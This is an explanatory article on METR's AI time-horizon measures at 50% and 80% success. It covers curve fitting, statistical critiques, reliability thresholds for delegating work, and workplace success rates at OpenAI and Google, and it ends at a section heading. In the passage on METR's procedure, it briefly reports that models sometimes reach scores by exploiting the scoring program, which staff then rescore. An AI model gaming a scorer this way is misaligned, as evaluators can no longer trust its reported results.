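# METR's AI time horizons at 50% and 80% success

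## What do the 50% and 80% horizons measure, and why does METR lead with 50%?

A time horizon measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the same work. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since used it to rate more than thirty models, mostly on software tasks. Its headline number is the 50% horizon, the task length at which METR expects a model to succeed about half the time. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, that was 2 hours 17 minutes. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the length at which it expects success four times in five, which was 25 minutes for GPT-5. METR reads both figures from the same curve, fitted to the same test runs.

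A task's human time, which METR also calls task length, is METR's measurement or estimate of how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR chose this unit because it wanted one scale that could hold both GPT-2, from 2019, and today's models. Ordinary benchmarks do this badly because each covers a narrow range of difficulty and new models soon reach its ceiling. In a podcast interview recorded in September 2025 (AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*), Rein, a METR researcher who co-wrote the original paper, described the aim as a vertical axis for charts of AI progress. Human time can place the language problems that researchers set models in the 2010s, which took people a few seconds, on the same scale as today's software problems, which take hours.

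### From timed people to a fitted curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) developed the procedure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using a suite of 170 tasks now called Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0). Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours and come from HCAST, a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One of these, which takes about 56 minutes, is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, with only example files to show the rules. The last seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems. A program scores every task, so the suite excludes work whose quality only a person could judge.

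For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in the relevant fields, who had about five years of experience on average. For HCAST, it paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. The 2025 paper uses more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, an average on a logarithmic scale that keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. METR's researchers estimated the human time for 21 tasks that had no such timings.

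METR leaves the failed attempts out, partly because many of them had little to do with difficulty. People got bored, lacked the right background, or gave up early because the pay scheme made it worthwhile to move on. But on the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so Kwa and colleagues expect that averaging only the successes underestimates the human times. That would make the models look somewhat weaker than they are.

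Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, raised a different worry: timing only people who are able to do a task may give similar times to tasks of very different difficulty. Someone who knows calculus might solve a simple differential equation in the couple of minutes that most people need to multiply 67 by 34. Rein did not dispute this, but said METR wants to factor expertise out. Models already answer exam questions that very few people can, yet they struggle with errands. Factoring out expertise leaves something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though Rein conceded that this idea was "mushy" and hard to measure.

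METR then connects the AI model to a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its commands, and has it attempt every task several times. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new measurements, gives six. METR counts each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Staff also look for runs in which the model got its score by exploiting the scoring program, and rescore them.

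METR then fits a curve to the results of each model separately, by logistic regression. This is the model's success curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and the fit estimates h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the probability falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so with β = 1 a task twice as long has half the odds. The probability is an average over many tasks of the same length, including some that the model always solves and some that it never does.

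The curve uses the logarithm of human time, which makes the step from 1 minute to 2 add as much difficulty as the step from 10 hours to 20. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the logarithmic assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

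To read off a horizon at any other success level p, one solves the equation for t. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the result:

p-horizon = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8 the bracket is 1/4, and so

80% horizon = h · 4^(−1/β)

Take a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. If its slope is 1, the 80% horizon is 60/4, or 15 minutes. If its slope is 0.6, the divisor is 4^1.67, which is about 10, and the 80% horizon drops to about 6 minutes. The two cases share a headline figure and differ by a factor of two and a half at the higher level. (These slopes go with natural logarithms. A fit in base 2 gives a β about 0.69 times as large and exactly the same horizons, so anyone comparing slopes between publications should check the base first.)

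### Whose hours these are

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. People often misread it as the time a model can work unattended. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they can write in one go what a programmer would write by trial and error. METR also wants a task to be a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

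The person in question is also new to the work. METR's tasks come with everything needed to do them, and METR compares the human times to what a new hire or a freelance contractor would need. Someone who already knows the project can be far quicker. Kwa and colleagues checked this on a handful of real issues from one of METR's code repositories, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The sample is tiny, but if the ratio were typical, a two-hour task on METR's scale would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

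### The gap between the two figures

Kwa and colleagues computed the 80% horizon to check whether their main finding, that horizons had grown exponentially since 2019, depended on the choice of 50%. They found that it did not, since the models' 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and their 50% horizons every 207 days. This difference is well within the margin of error (the 95% interval for the 50% figure alone runs from 166 to 240 days). In the first version of the paper, the two doubling times were 213 and 212 days. However, the 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons. They concluded that models which sometimes succeed at difficult tasks still could not reliably perform tasks of moderate length.

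In the formula, a ratio of 4 between the horizons corresponds to a slope (β) of 1, and a ratio of 6 to a slope of about 0.77. If every model had the same slope, the ratio would be constant and both horizons would double at the same rate. The near-identical doubling times therefore indicate that β showed no strong drift between 2019 and early 2025.

METR's published pairs show how the gap has looked for particular models. TH1.1 is the enlarged suite that METR introduced in January 2026.

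| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | TH1.0 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | TH1.0 | 5 minutes | 1 minute | about 5 |
| o3 (2025) | TH1.0 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | TH1.0 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), first estimate | TH1.1 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | about 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), corrected | TH1.1 | about 12 h | 1 h 10 min | about 10 |

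The o3 and GPT-5 rows come from METR's report on GPT-5, as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum comments. These figures can change. The revised paper by Kwa and colleagues puts o3 at around 110 minutes, compared with 92 in the GPT-5 report.

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, has two rows because METR found a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR explains that, until 3 March 2026, its regression included a penalty term that kept it from finding the best-fitting values of h and β. The corrected curve for Claude Opus 4.6 is steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon by two and a half hours and raised the 80% horizon by seven minutes. The 50% horizon is still about 10 times the 80% horizon, which implies a slope near 0.6, well below the 2025 range. The change of task suite may explain some of that difference, and the earlier rows predate the correction, so the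 table is weak evidence that newer models are less consistent. If they are, the 80% trend lags behind the 50% trend, which affects forecasts.

### Why the headline is 50%

METR leads with 50% partly because of where its method comes from. Kwa and colleagues adapted it from item response theory, a branch of psychometrics that places test-takers and test questions on a common scale of difficulty. As in that theory, they look for the difficulty at which the subject has a 50% chance of success. In METR's equation this point is h, one of the two fitted parameters, whereas a horizon at any other success rate depends on both h and β and is affected by errors in both. The curve of success rate against the logarithm of human time is also steepest at 50%, so a small error in the success rate changes the horizon least there.

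METR's public reasons are mostly about data, and it gives them in reply to people who ask for a much higher level, such as 99%. Measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones. By the formula, the model with a 60-minute horizon has a 99% horizon of 36 seconds if the slope is 1, and below 2 seconds if the slope is 0.6. Timing people on such tasks is awkward because METR's usual set-up adds a few seconds to tens of seconds of overhead, and Kwa and colleagues had to build a separate web application to time their shortest tasks. Their suite also had few tasks between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes long.

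METR also warns that results at 99% would depend much more on choices of method and on tasks that may be broken. If one task in a hundred has a bug that makes it impossible to pass, a perfect model scores 99%, so the bug alone uses up all the failures that a 99% threshold allows. The same bug hardly matters at 50%. Kwa and colleagues wrote that their data did not let them measure horizons confidently even at levels such as 95%.

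These arguments are persuasive against leading with a 99% horizon, but less so against 80%, which METR does measure and publish. The case for 50% over 80% rests more on the parallel trends. If both horizons double at the same pace, a reader who follows only one loses little information about the rate of progress. METR also expects the true horizons at higher success rates to show a similar trend, which seems to me the weakest part of the case.

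The 50% and 80% horizons are both read from the same fitted curve, so we can learn little from their agreement about the far end of the curve, where there is hardly any data.

Risk is another reason to lead with 50%. METR measures software and research skills largely because it worries about what highly autonomous systems could do with them. Kwa and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks, even at 50% reliability, could transform society and perhaps cause catastrophic harm. A model that succeeds half the time therefore matters to someone watching for danger, though an employer deciding what to delegate may need higher reliability.

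### Longer tasks and the update of November 2026

A 50% horizon is easy to estimate only when the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, and by early 2026 the suite was running short of tasks long enough for the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave new estimates for 14 of the 33 models that already had one. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, and the combined trend showed the horizon doubling every 196 days. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the tasks that drove the original calculation had mostly taken contractors 8 hours or less.

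Claude Opus 4.6 shows the effect. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave its 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and attributed the wide interval to a nearly saturated task suite. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the central figure literally. The suite had only 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The same model's 80% horizon was 1 hour 10 minutes, a range where METR had many more tasks, so the practical case for leading with 50% now partly favoured 80%.

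METR published an updated version of its time-horizon chart on 20 November 2026. The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's evaluations of public models and found that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that calls for judgement than on coding. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

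Longer tasks make it easier to estimate a long 50% horizon precisely, but that figure alone is still compatible with a wide range of 80% horizons. Suppose a model had a 50% horizon of 24 hours. Its 80% horizon would be 6 hours with a slope of 1, but a little under two and a half hours with the slope of about 0.6 that the corrected figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply.

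## How far can the estimates at 80% and above be trusted?

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's 2025 paper, wrote in January 2026 that the 80% horizon was "kind of an afterthought". In the same note for METR, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, he warned that the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% one. Because h and β together fix the whole success curve, results at one end change the estimate at the other, so a model that improves on hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

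A model can do at least as well as its predecessor at every task length and still get a shorter 80% horizon, as a made-up case shows. Suppose a model solves 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A logistic curve with a slope of 1 passes through all three points, and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The model's successor does exactly as well on the two shorter groups but solves 40% of the four-hour tasks. No logistic curve passes through these three points. If the groups count equally, the best fit is flatter than before and puts the 50% horizon at about 97 minutes, up from 60, and the 80% horizon at just under 11 minutes, down from 15.

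Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, and recommends one for measuring higher success levels on a large enough benchmark. METR kept the logistic curve partly because it is easy to understand and quick to compute (reproducing the results takes about 300,000 fits). METR also had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters.

### A few failures on easy tasks

In March 2026 Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tested how much the horizons depend on modelling choices. In a note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Barry attributes much of the trouble at 80% to the shortest tasks in the suite. A logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost certainly succeed at very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. The fitting procedure penalizes a failure three times as heavily where the curve predicted 99.9% success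 as where it predicted 90%. These failures therefore flatten the whole curve, which raises a strong model's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon.

Barry measured the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into successes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. The ratio between the two horizons fell from about 10 to a little over 4, close to the ratios of the 2025 models. Failures on easy tasks may therefore explain much of the wide gap for this model. A user would care about those failures too, but they are poor evidence of how the model does on tasks of an hour or two.

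No other model's 50% horizon fell much in this test. Opus 4.6's horizon was the closest to the upper end of the suite, which had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrained its curve at long task lengths. The longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 should help with this, but they don't address failures on short tasks.

The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had worked in the same direction. It added an unwanted penalty that grew with the square of the slope, which made every curve a little too flat. According to Barry, correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons, with larger increases for earlier models.

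### Other curves and other tasks

Barry then fitted eleven other kinds of curve. Some allow for a small failure rate on even the easiest tasks, and some assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the horizons from the reasonable curves differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%. Across recent models, these curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

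To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked how well it predicted the missing results. A logistic with a single slope for all models predicted them best. When every model has the same slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information. With Barry's shared slope, that fraction is a little under one fifth, and Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes and a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours. Models may still differ in consistency, but estimating a separate slope for each one introduced more error through noise than it removed.

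Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public. Using only the private tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, and its 80% horizon by about a quarter, to about 51 minutes. Most recent models' 80% horizons also fell somewhat, which did not tend to happen in the other checks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry attributed Opus 4.6's drop to its high scores on a handful of machine-learning research problems.

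### Noise in the human times

The standard fit treats the human time for each task as exact. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' guesses fall within a factor of 4. Cotra notes that guesses are more common among the long tasks.

Errors like these also flatten the curve. If a task that really takes four hours has a recorded time of 30 minutes, a model's failures on it count as failures on a short task, which lowers the 80% horizon. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, which raises the 50% horizon of the best models.

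Barry estimated the size of the effect with SIMEX, a technique that adds extra noise in steps, measures how the horizons change, and extends that trend back to zero noise. With METR's usual curve, this lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon from 1 hour 10 minutes to 1 hour 16 minutes. Barry does not put much weight on the exact values, but estimates that 80% horizons in general should be perhaps 20% higher, with anything from no change to 50% higher still possible.

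These errors are random and partly cancel over many tasks, unlike errors that all go in the same direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the pace of progress is much better established than the level of any one horizon.

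### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued for a correction of about a factor of ten, far larger than any discussed so far. Moss fitted a model from item response theory in which every task has its own difficulty. Longer tasks are harder on average, but two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. An 80% horizon can then mean either Moss's *typical* horizon, the length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for that length, or the *marginal* horizon, the length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a randomly chosen task of that length.

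A model might solve easy ten-minute tasks 99% of the time, average ones 80% and hard ones 17%. Its 80% horizon for a task of typical difficulty is then ten minutes, but if the three kinds are equally common, its chance on a random ten-minute task is only 65%. The hard tasks lower the average by far more than the easy ones raise it, because success rates can't exceed 100%. If halving a task's length doubles the odds of success, and the spread in difficulty stays the same, tasks must be about four times shorter before the model has an 80% chance on a random one. At the 50% level, the three rates might be 95%, 50% and 5%, which average 50%, so the horizon is the same for a typical task and a random one.

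Moss found a much larger gap than this in METR's data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's published figure of 15 minutes. Moss interpreted METR's figure as roughly a typical horizon and argued that practical users need the marginal one.

Kwa and Barry agreed that the marginal definition is right, but replied in the comments on Moss's post that METR's method is already close to it. When METR fits its curve, the data near one hour include every run on every task of about that length, easy or hard, so the spread in difficulty flattens the curve. METR never calculates an average difficulty for a given length, so it cannot compute the typical horizon. Moss conceded that METR's method does not measure the typical horizon, but doubted that it measures the marginal one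 either, because METR does not explicitly average over the differences between tasks.

Kwa and Barry have the stronger argument here. A curve fitted to raw outcomes against human completion time estimates the average success rate at each task length, whether or not the equation includes task difficulty. The logistic shape may be wrong, but METR's figure is an attempt to estimate the marginal horizon.

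This does not explain why Moss's marginal figures were so low. Barry had separately built a Bayesian version of METR's analysis that also used the marginal definition, and its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. Its 50% horizons were often somewhat higher too, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. For what Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's marginal estimate was 5 minutes and METR's was 42. Two analyses using the same definition therefore differed by more than a factor of ten, with Barry's estimates above METR's and Moss's below.

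Barry guessed that the human times explain it. Moss measured the spread in difficulty on all tasks, including those whose human times METR's researchers had only guessed. A bad guess looks the same as an unusually hard or easy task, so it widens the apparent spread and shortens the marginal horizon. Barry defined the horizon on timed tasks only. By his rough count, people had timed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. Moss agreed that this was plausible and added that estimates of 80% horizons currently depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

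Later work by Drew Nguyen and Fithian also counts against a tenfold error. One of their two curves gives each task its own difficulty and averages over the spread, as Moss's marginal definition requires. Both curves allow for difficulty staying roughly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Both predicted success on task families left out of the fit better than a shared-slope logistic did. They also did better on a score that depends only on where the horizons between 75% and 85% lie. Most of the improvement was for AIs with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and all three curves nearly coincided for the strongest AIs. If METR's figures for the strongest AIs were ten times too long, the two better-fitting curves should have given much shorter horizons.

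However, the flat stretch, where success hardly changes with task length, is a problem for the 80% horizon in particular, because a small error in the success rate there shifts the horizon a long way. The published 80% horizons of o3 (20 minutes) and GPT-5 (25 minutes) both lie in this stretch.

### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

There is enough data to estimate horizons at 80%, though analysts disagree by a factor of two. Kwa wrote that horizons at 99% and above cannot be fitted without much larger and better benchmarks, and estimated that 99% would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length. A model that fails 1% of the time would be expected to fail three of 300 tasks, and would have about a 5% chance of failing none. With 100 tasks, it would have more than a one-in-three chance of passing them all, and in that case an evaluator could not tell it from a perfect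 model. TH1.1 has only 228 tasks in total, ranging in length from about a second to 30 hours. Running the same tasks more often is a poor substitute for adding new ones, because repeated runs of a task mostly end the same way.

The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. Kwa points out that if faulty tasks limited every model to 98% success, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. The models may also have a maximum success rate below 100%. One of Barry's alternative curves caps success at 99.5% on even the easiest tasks, a value loosely inspired by research on how often people fail at trivial tasks. A model with a cap below 99% would have no 99% horizon.

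The remaining option is to fit a curve where there are data and extend it to 99%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple curve. It assumes a constant hazard, which means that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human time the task takes. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. One would expect this if a task were a long chain of steps and the agent had to get every one right.

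If the chance of failure is constant for each minute of a task (a constant hazard), the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25 times its 50% horizon, which Ord considered within the margin of error of 0.32.

A Weibull curve adds one parameter, its shape, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on. A shape of 1 gives a constant hazard and a shape below 1 a falling one, so that an agent that has got through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. For a 50% horizon of h, the horizon at success level p is

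p-horizon = h · (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/shape)

The table applies this formula and METR's logistic one to a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 52 min | 10 min |
| Logistic, slope 1 | 3 h | 7 min |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 37 seconds |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 1 h 11 min | 20 seconds |

Every curve has the same 50% horizon, but the longest estimate is a little over three times the shortest at 80% success and about thirty times at 99%.

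Choosing among the curves is hard because they differ most where there is the least data. In February 2026, after seeing Weibull curves fitted to METR's results, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds. A Weibull shape parameter below 1 means that the hazard declines, and the fitted value was significantly below 1 for every AI model. It was mostly near 0.6 for the models and about 0.37 for people. The logistic fitted METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord leaned towards the Weibull because it was more plausible in advance. By Ord's comparison, the Weibull's 99% horizon was one twentieth of the logistic's, and Ord called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

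The inference about falling hazards is invalid because the success curve alone cannot show how the risk of failure changes within a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved this. Suppose that every task has a constant hazard, but that the hazard is high for some tasks and low for others. As length increases, agents soon fail most of the high-hazard tasks, so the tasks they still complete are mostly low-hazard ones. The average hazard then appears to fall with length, even though the hazard within each task is constant. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

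Zhao showed that differences between tasks can produce any logistic success curve with a slope of 1 or less in this way. A curve with slope β is compatible with any Weibull shape of β or more within the tasks. Opus 4.6 has a slope near 0.6, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. Zhao also simulated tasks with constant hazards that differed from task to task. A Weibull fit to the results gave a shape of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that had persuaded Ord.

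The proof concerns what happens inside a task, so it does not by itself favour any of the 99% figures in the table. But it shows that quite different accounts of failure lead to the same curve, which weakens the case for choosing a curve because its account sounds plausible. Comparing repeated runs of a task gives some further evidence. Zhao found no sign of falling hazards in those comparisons, but the result depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with METR's data. A direct test would need agents to attempt the same task at several lengths, for example just its first part, then a longer part, and then the whole.

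## What success rate does practical use require?

Many critics of the 50% horizon want a higher success rate because they read a horizon as a guide to what people can delegate to an AI. They argue that people who delegate work need dependable results, which a model that fails half the time does not provide. Anyone who delegates two-hour tasks to a model because its 50% horizon is two hours will therefore expect too much.

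In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay written soon after METR's first paper, the research institute Epoch AI asked why AI had automated so little work if the best model could do hour-long tasks. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people still write their own. One of the essay's three answers was that AI isn't reliable enough, because real tasks often need a success rate of 95% or more. Self-driving cars are the classic example. Naively extending METR's curve to 99% cut the best model's horizon from an hour to less than a minute. Epoch AI concluded that reliability requirements could shrink the horizon more than tenfold, but it also said that the right success rate for most work is unclear, which weakens the argument.

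Some critics have asked METR for a 99.9% horizon, citing self-driving cars. They argue that engineers have more or less solved each component of driving, but a car that combines them still fails too often. An agent that has to complete many tasks in a row would have the same problem. If each of ten tasks has an 80% chance of success and one failure ruins the result, the chance of completing all ten is about 11%. With a 99% chance per task, it is about 90%, and with 99.9%, about 99%.

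This arithmetic assumes that tasks succeed or fail independently and that nobody notices a failure before the next task begins. Most people make at least one mistake when they type a thousand characters, but they still produce clean documents because they correct themselves. METR counts only the final result of a task, so a model can also find and fix its mistakes as it works.

### What a failure costs

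The success rate a user needs depends mostly on how serious a failure is and whether anyone catches it. For example, an employee might have a task that takes one hour by hand. If instructing the AI and checking its work takes 15 minutes, the check catches every failure, and the employee does the task by hand after a failure, then the expected time at a success rate of p is 15 + 60 · (1 − p) minutes. This is less than an hour whenever p is above 25%. A model with 50% success cuts the average time to 45 minutes, and one with 80% success cuts it to 27 minutes.

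Now suppose that nobody checks the work. Each success saves 55 minutes, because the instructions take only 5, but each error takes 50 hours to fix. Delegation saves time on average only if 55 · p is greater than 3,000 · (1 − p), so the success rate p must be above about 98%. At 80% success, each delegated task loses more than nine hours on average. The 50-hour figure is made up, and the threshold depends on it. If an error took 5 hours to fix, the threshold would be about 85%.

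A lot of real checking falls between these cases. Suppose the 15-minute check misses one failure in ten, and a missed failure wastes 50 hours. The table adds this case and shows the 50% horizon the model would need to break even on the one-hour task, if its success curve has a slope of 1.

| Checking | Success rate needed | 50% horizon needed |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every failure | 25% | 20 minutes |
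| Misses one failure in ten | 87% | about 7 hours |
| None | 98% | about 55 hours |

The last row relies on the far end of the curve, where nobody has good data. Even so, the same one-hour task can require very different models depending on how well someone checks the result.

Kwa gives a similar threshold in a note for METR, writing that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. Kwa described these tasks as both reliability-critical and hard to verify. A reliability-critical task may not need such a high rate if its results are easy to check. For example, a faulty change to a customer database can be very expensive, but a trial run on a copy may reveal the fault before it does any harm.

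Kwa also said that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate every shorter task. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation either, because a model that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. In the first case above, checking would take longer. If instructing and checking took 30 minutes of the hour, delegation would save time only at success rates above 50%, and if they took 48 minutes, only above 80%.

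### Repeated runs mostly agree

A 50% success rate can describe a model that is unpredictable on every task, or one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Users would want to treat the two very differently. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, use "reliability" only for repeated attempts under fixed conditions. They cite Rabanser and colleagues, who call for a science of agent reliability that measures repeated attempts and variation between tasks.

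GPT-5 falls between the two extremes. METR reports that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found even more consistency across all of METR's tasks and AIs, with every run ending the same way for 83% of AI-task pairs. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and had succeeded at the rates the fitted curves predict.

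Zhao reports a result from Merlet Echavarría that expresses agreement between runs as a horizon. The task length at which a model succeeds on all four of four runs half the time is 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on TH1.0, and 2.39 times shorter on TH1.1. The two horizons would be equal if the model always or never solved each task. If tasks of the same length were equally hard and runs were independent, the model would need an 84% success rate on each run to have an even chance of four successes in a row, which would make the horizon 5.3 times shorter with a slope of 1.

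Retrying is less useful when a model's runs tend to succeed or fail on the same tasks. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the third of its tasks with mixed results, which gives it an overall success rate of 50%. After one failure, a second attempt has only a one in six chance of success, because most failures come from tasks that the model never solves. If the second attempt also took 15 minutes to instruct and check, it would not be worth making, since delegation in that example saves time only above 25% success. Unlimited retries would raise the share of tasks solved from a half to two thirds at most, and only if someone could recognize the correct results.

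The same agreement makes it more useful to choose tasks well. With these numbers, if GPT-5 has solved a task once, it has a five-in-six chance of solving it the next time. A user who learns which jobs the model handles can therefore do much better than 50% on tasks of this length. But new jobs rarely repeat old ones exactly, so the user also has to judge which jobs are similar enough.

### Skilled people fail too

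People may not meet a 99% standard themselves. Epoch AI points out that the people METR timed succeeded at nearly all the 4-second tasks but only about half of the hour-long ones. It considers this a weak defence of the models, though, because many of the human failures had little to do with difficulty. METR also rewarded speed, so the success rate is a poor guide to what careful experts can do. It would be fairer to tell both people and models to keep testing their work until they are confident in it.

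Human error also lowers the success rate the AI needs. In the case without checking, if the employee would make the same 50-hour mistake on 5% of tasks, the AI needs to succeed only about 93% of the time, instead of 98%. For an employer, the relevant standard is the person who would otherwise do the work. Some forecasters define horizons by human success rates for a similar reason.

### Success rates at OpenAI and Google

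OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports how often coding agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers delegate to them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) gives the main results. From March to October, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over this period, so the agents may have improved, or the researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate.

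OpenAI's researchers heavily use agents that fail at more than half of these longer tasks. At list prices, the median use in October would cost $2,400 per researcher per day. That does not prove the agents are worth the money, and some researchers complained of poor research judgement and "AI slop". But the losses from failure are often small in AI research, because an experiment can run in isolation on a fixed budget, and many experiments produce nothing useful even when people run them.

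Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours. Intervening may take much less work than doing the whole task by hand. METR's horizons don't account for such help because its agents work alone.

If 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the two ranges of task length, fitting METR's formula to the two October success rates gives a slope of about 0.66 and rough horizons of 2 hours 13 minutes at 50% success and 16 minutes at 80%. The March rates give 51 minutes at 50% and 13 minutes at 80%. By this estimate, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon barely changed, but both 80% figures are extrapolated from much longer tasks, so they cannot show whether agents improved on short ones.

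Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google contradict extrapolations of METR's trend. Naam estimated METR horizons for recent models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. At 80% success, the estimates for matching models were 33 times OpenAI's workplace horizon and 41 times Google's. The estimate for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply workplace horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

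Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which FutureSearch says lists both of Google's capability thresholds for machine-learning research as not reached. Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

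### Why the workplace horizons are so much shorter

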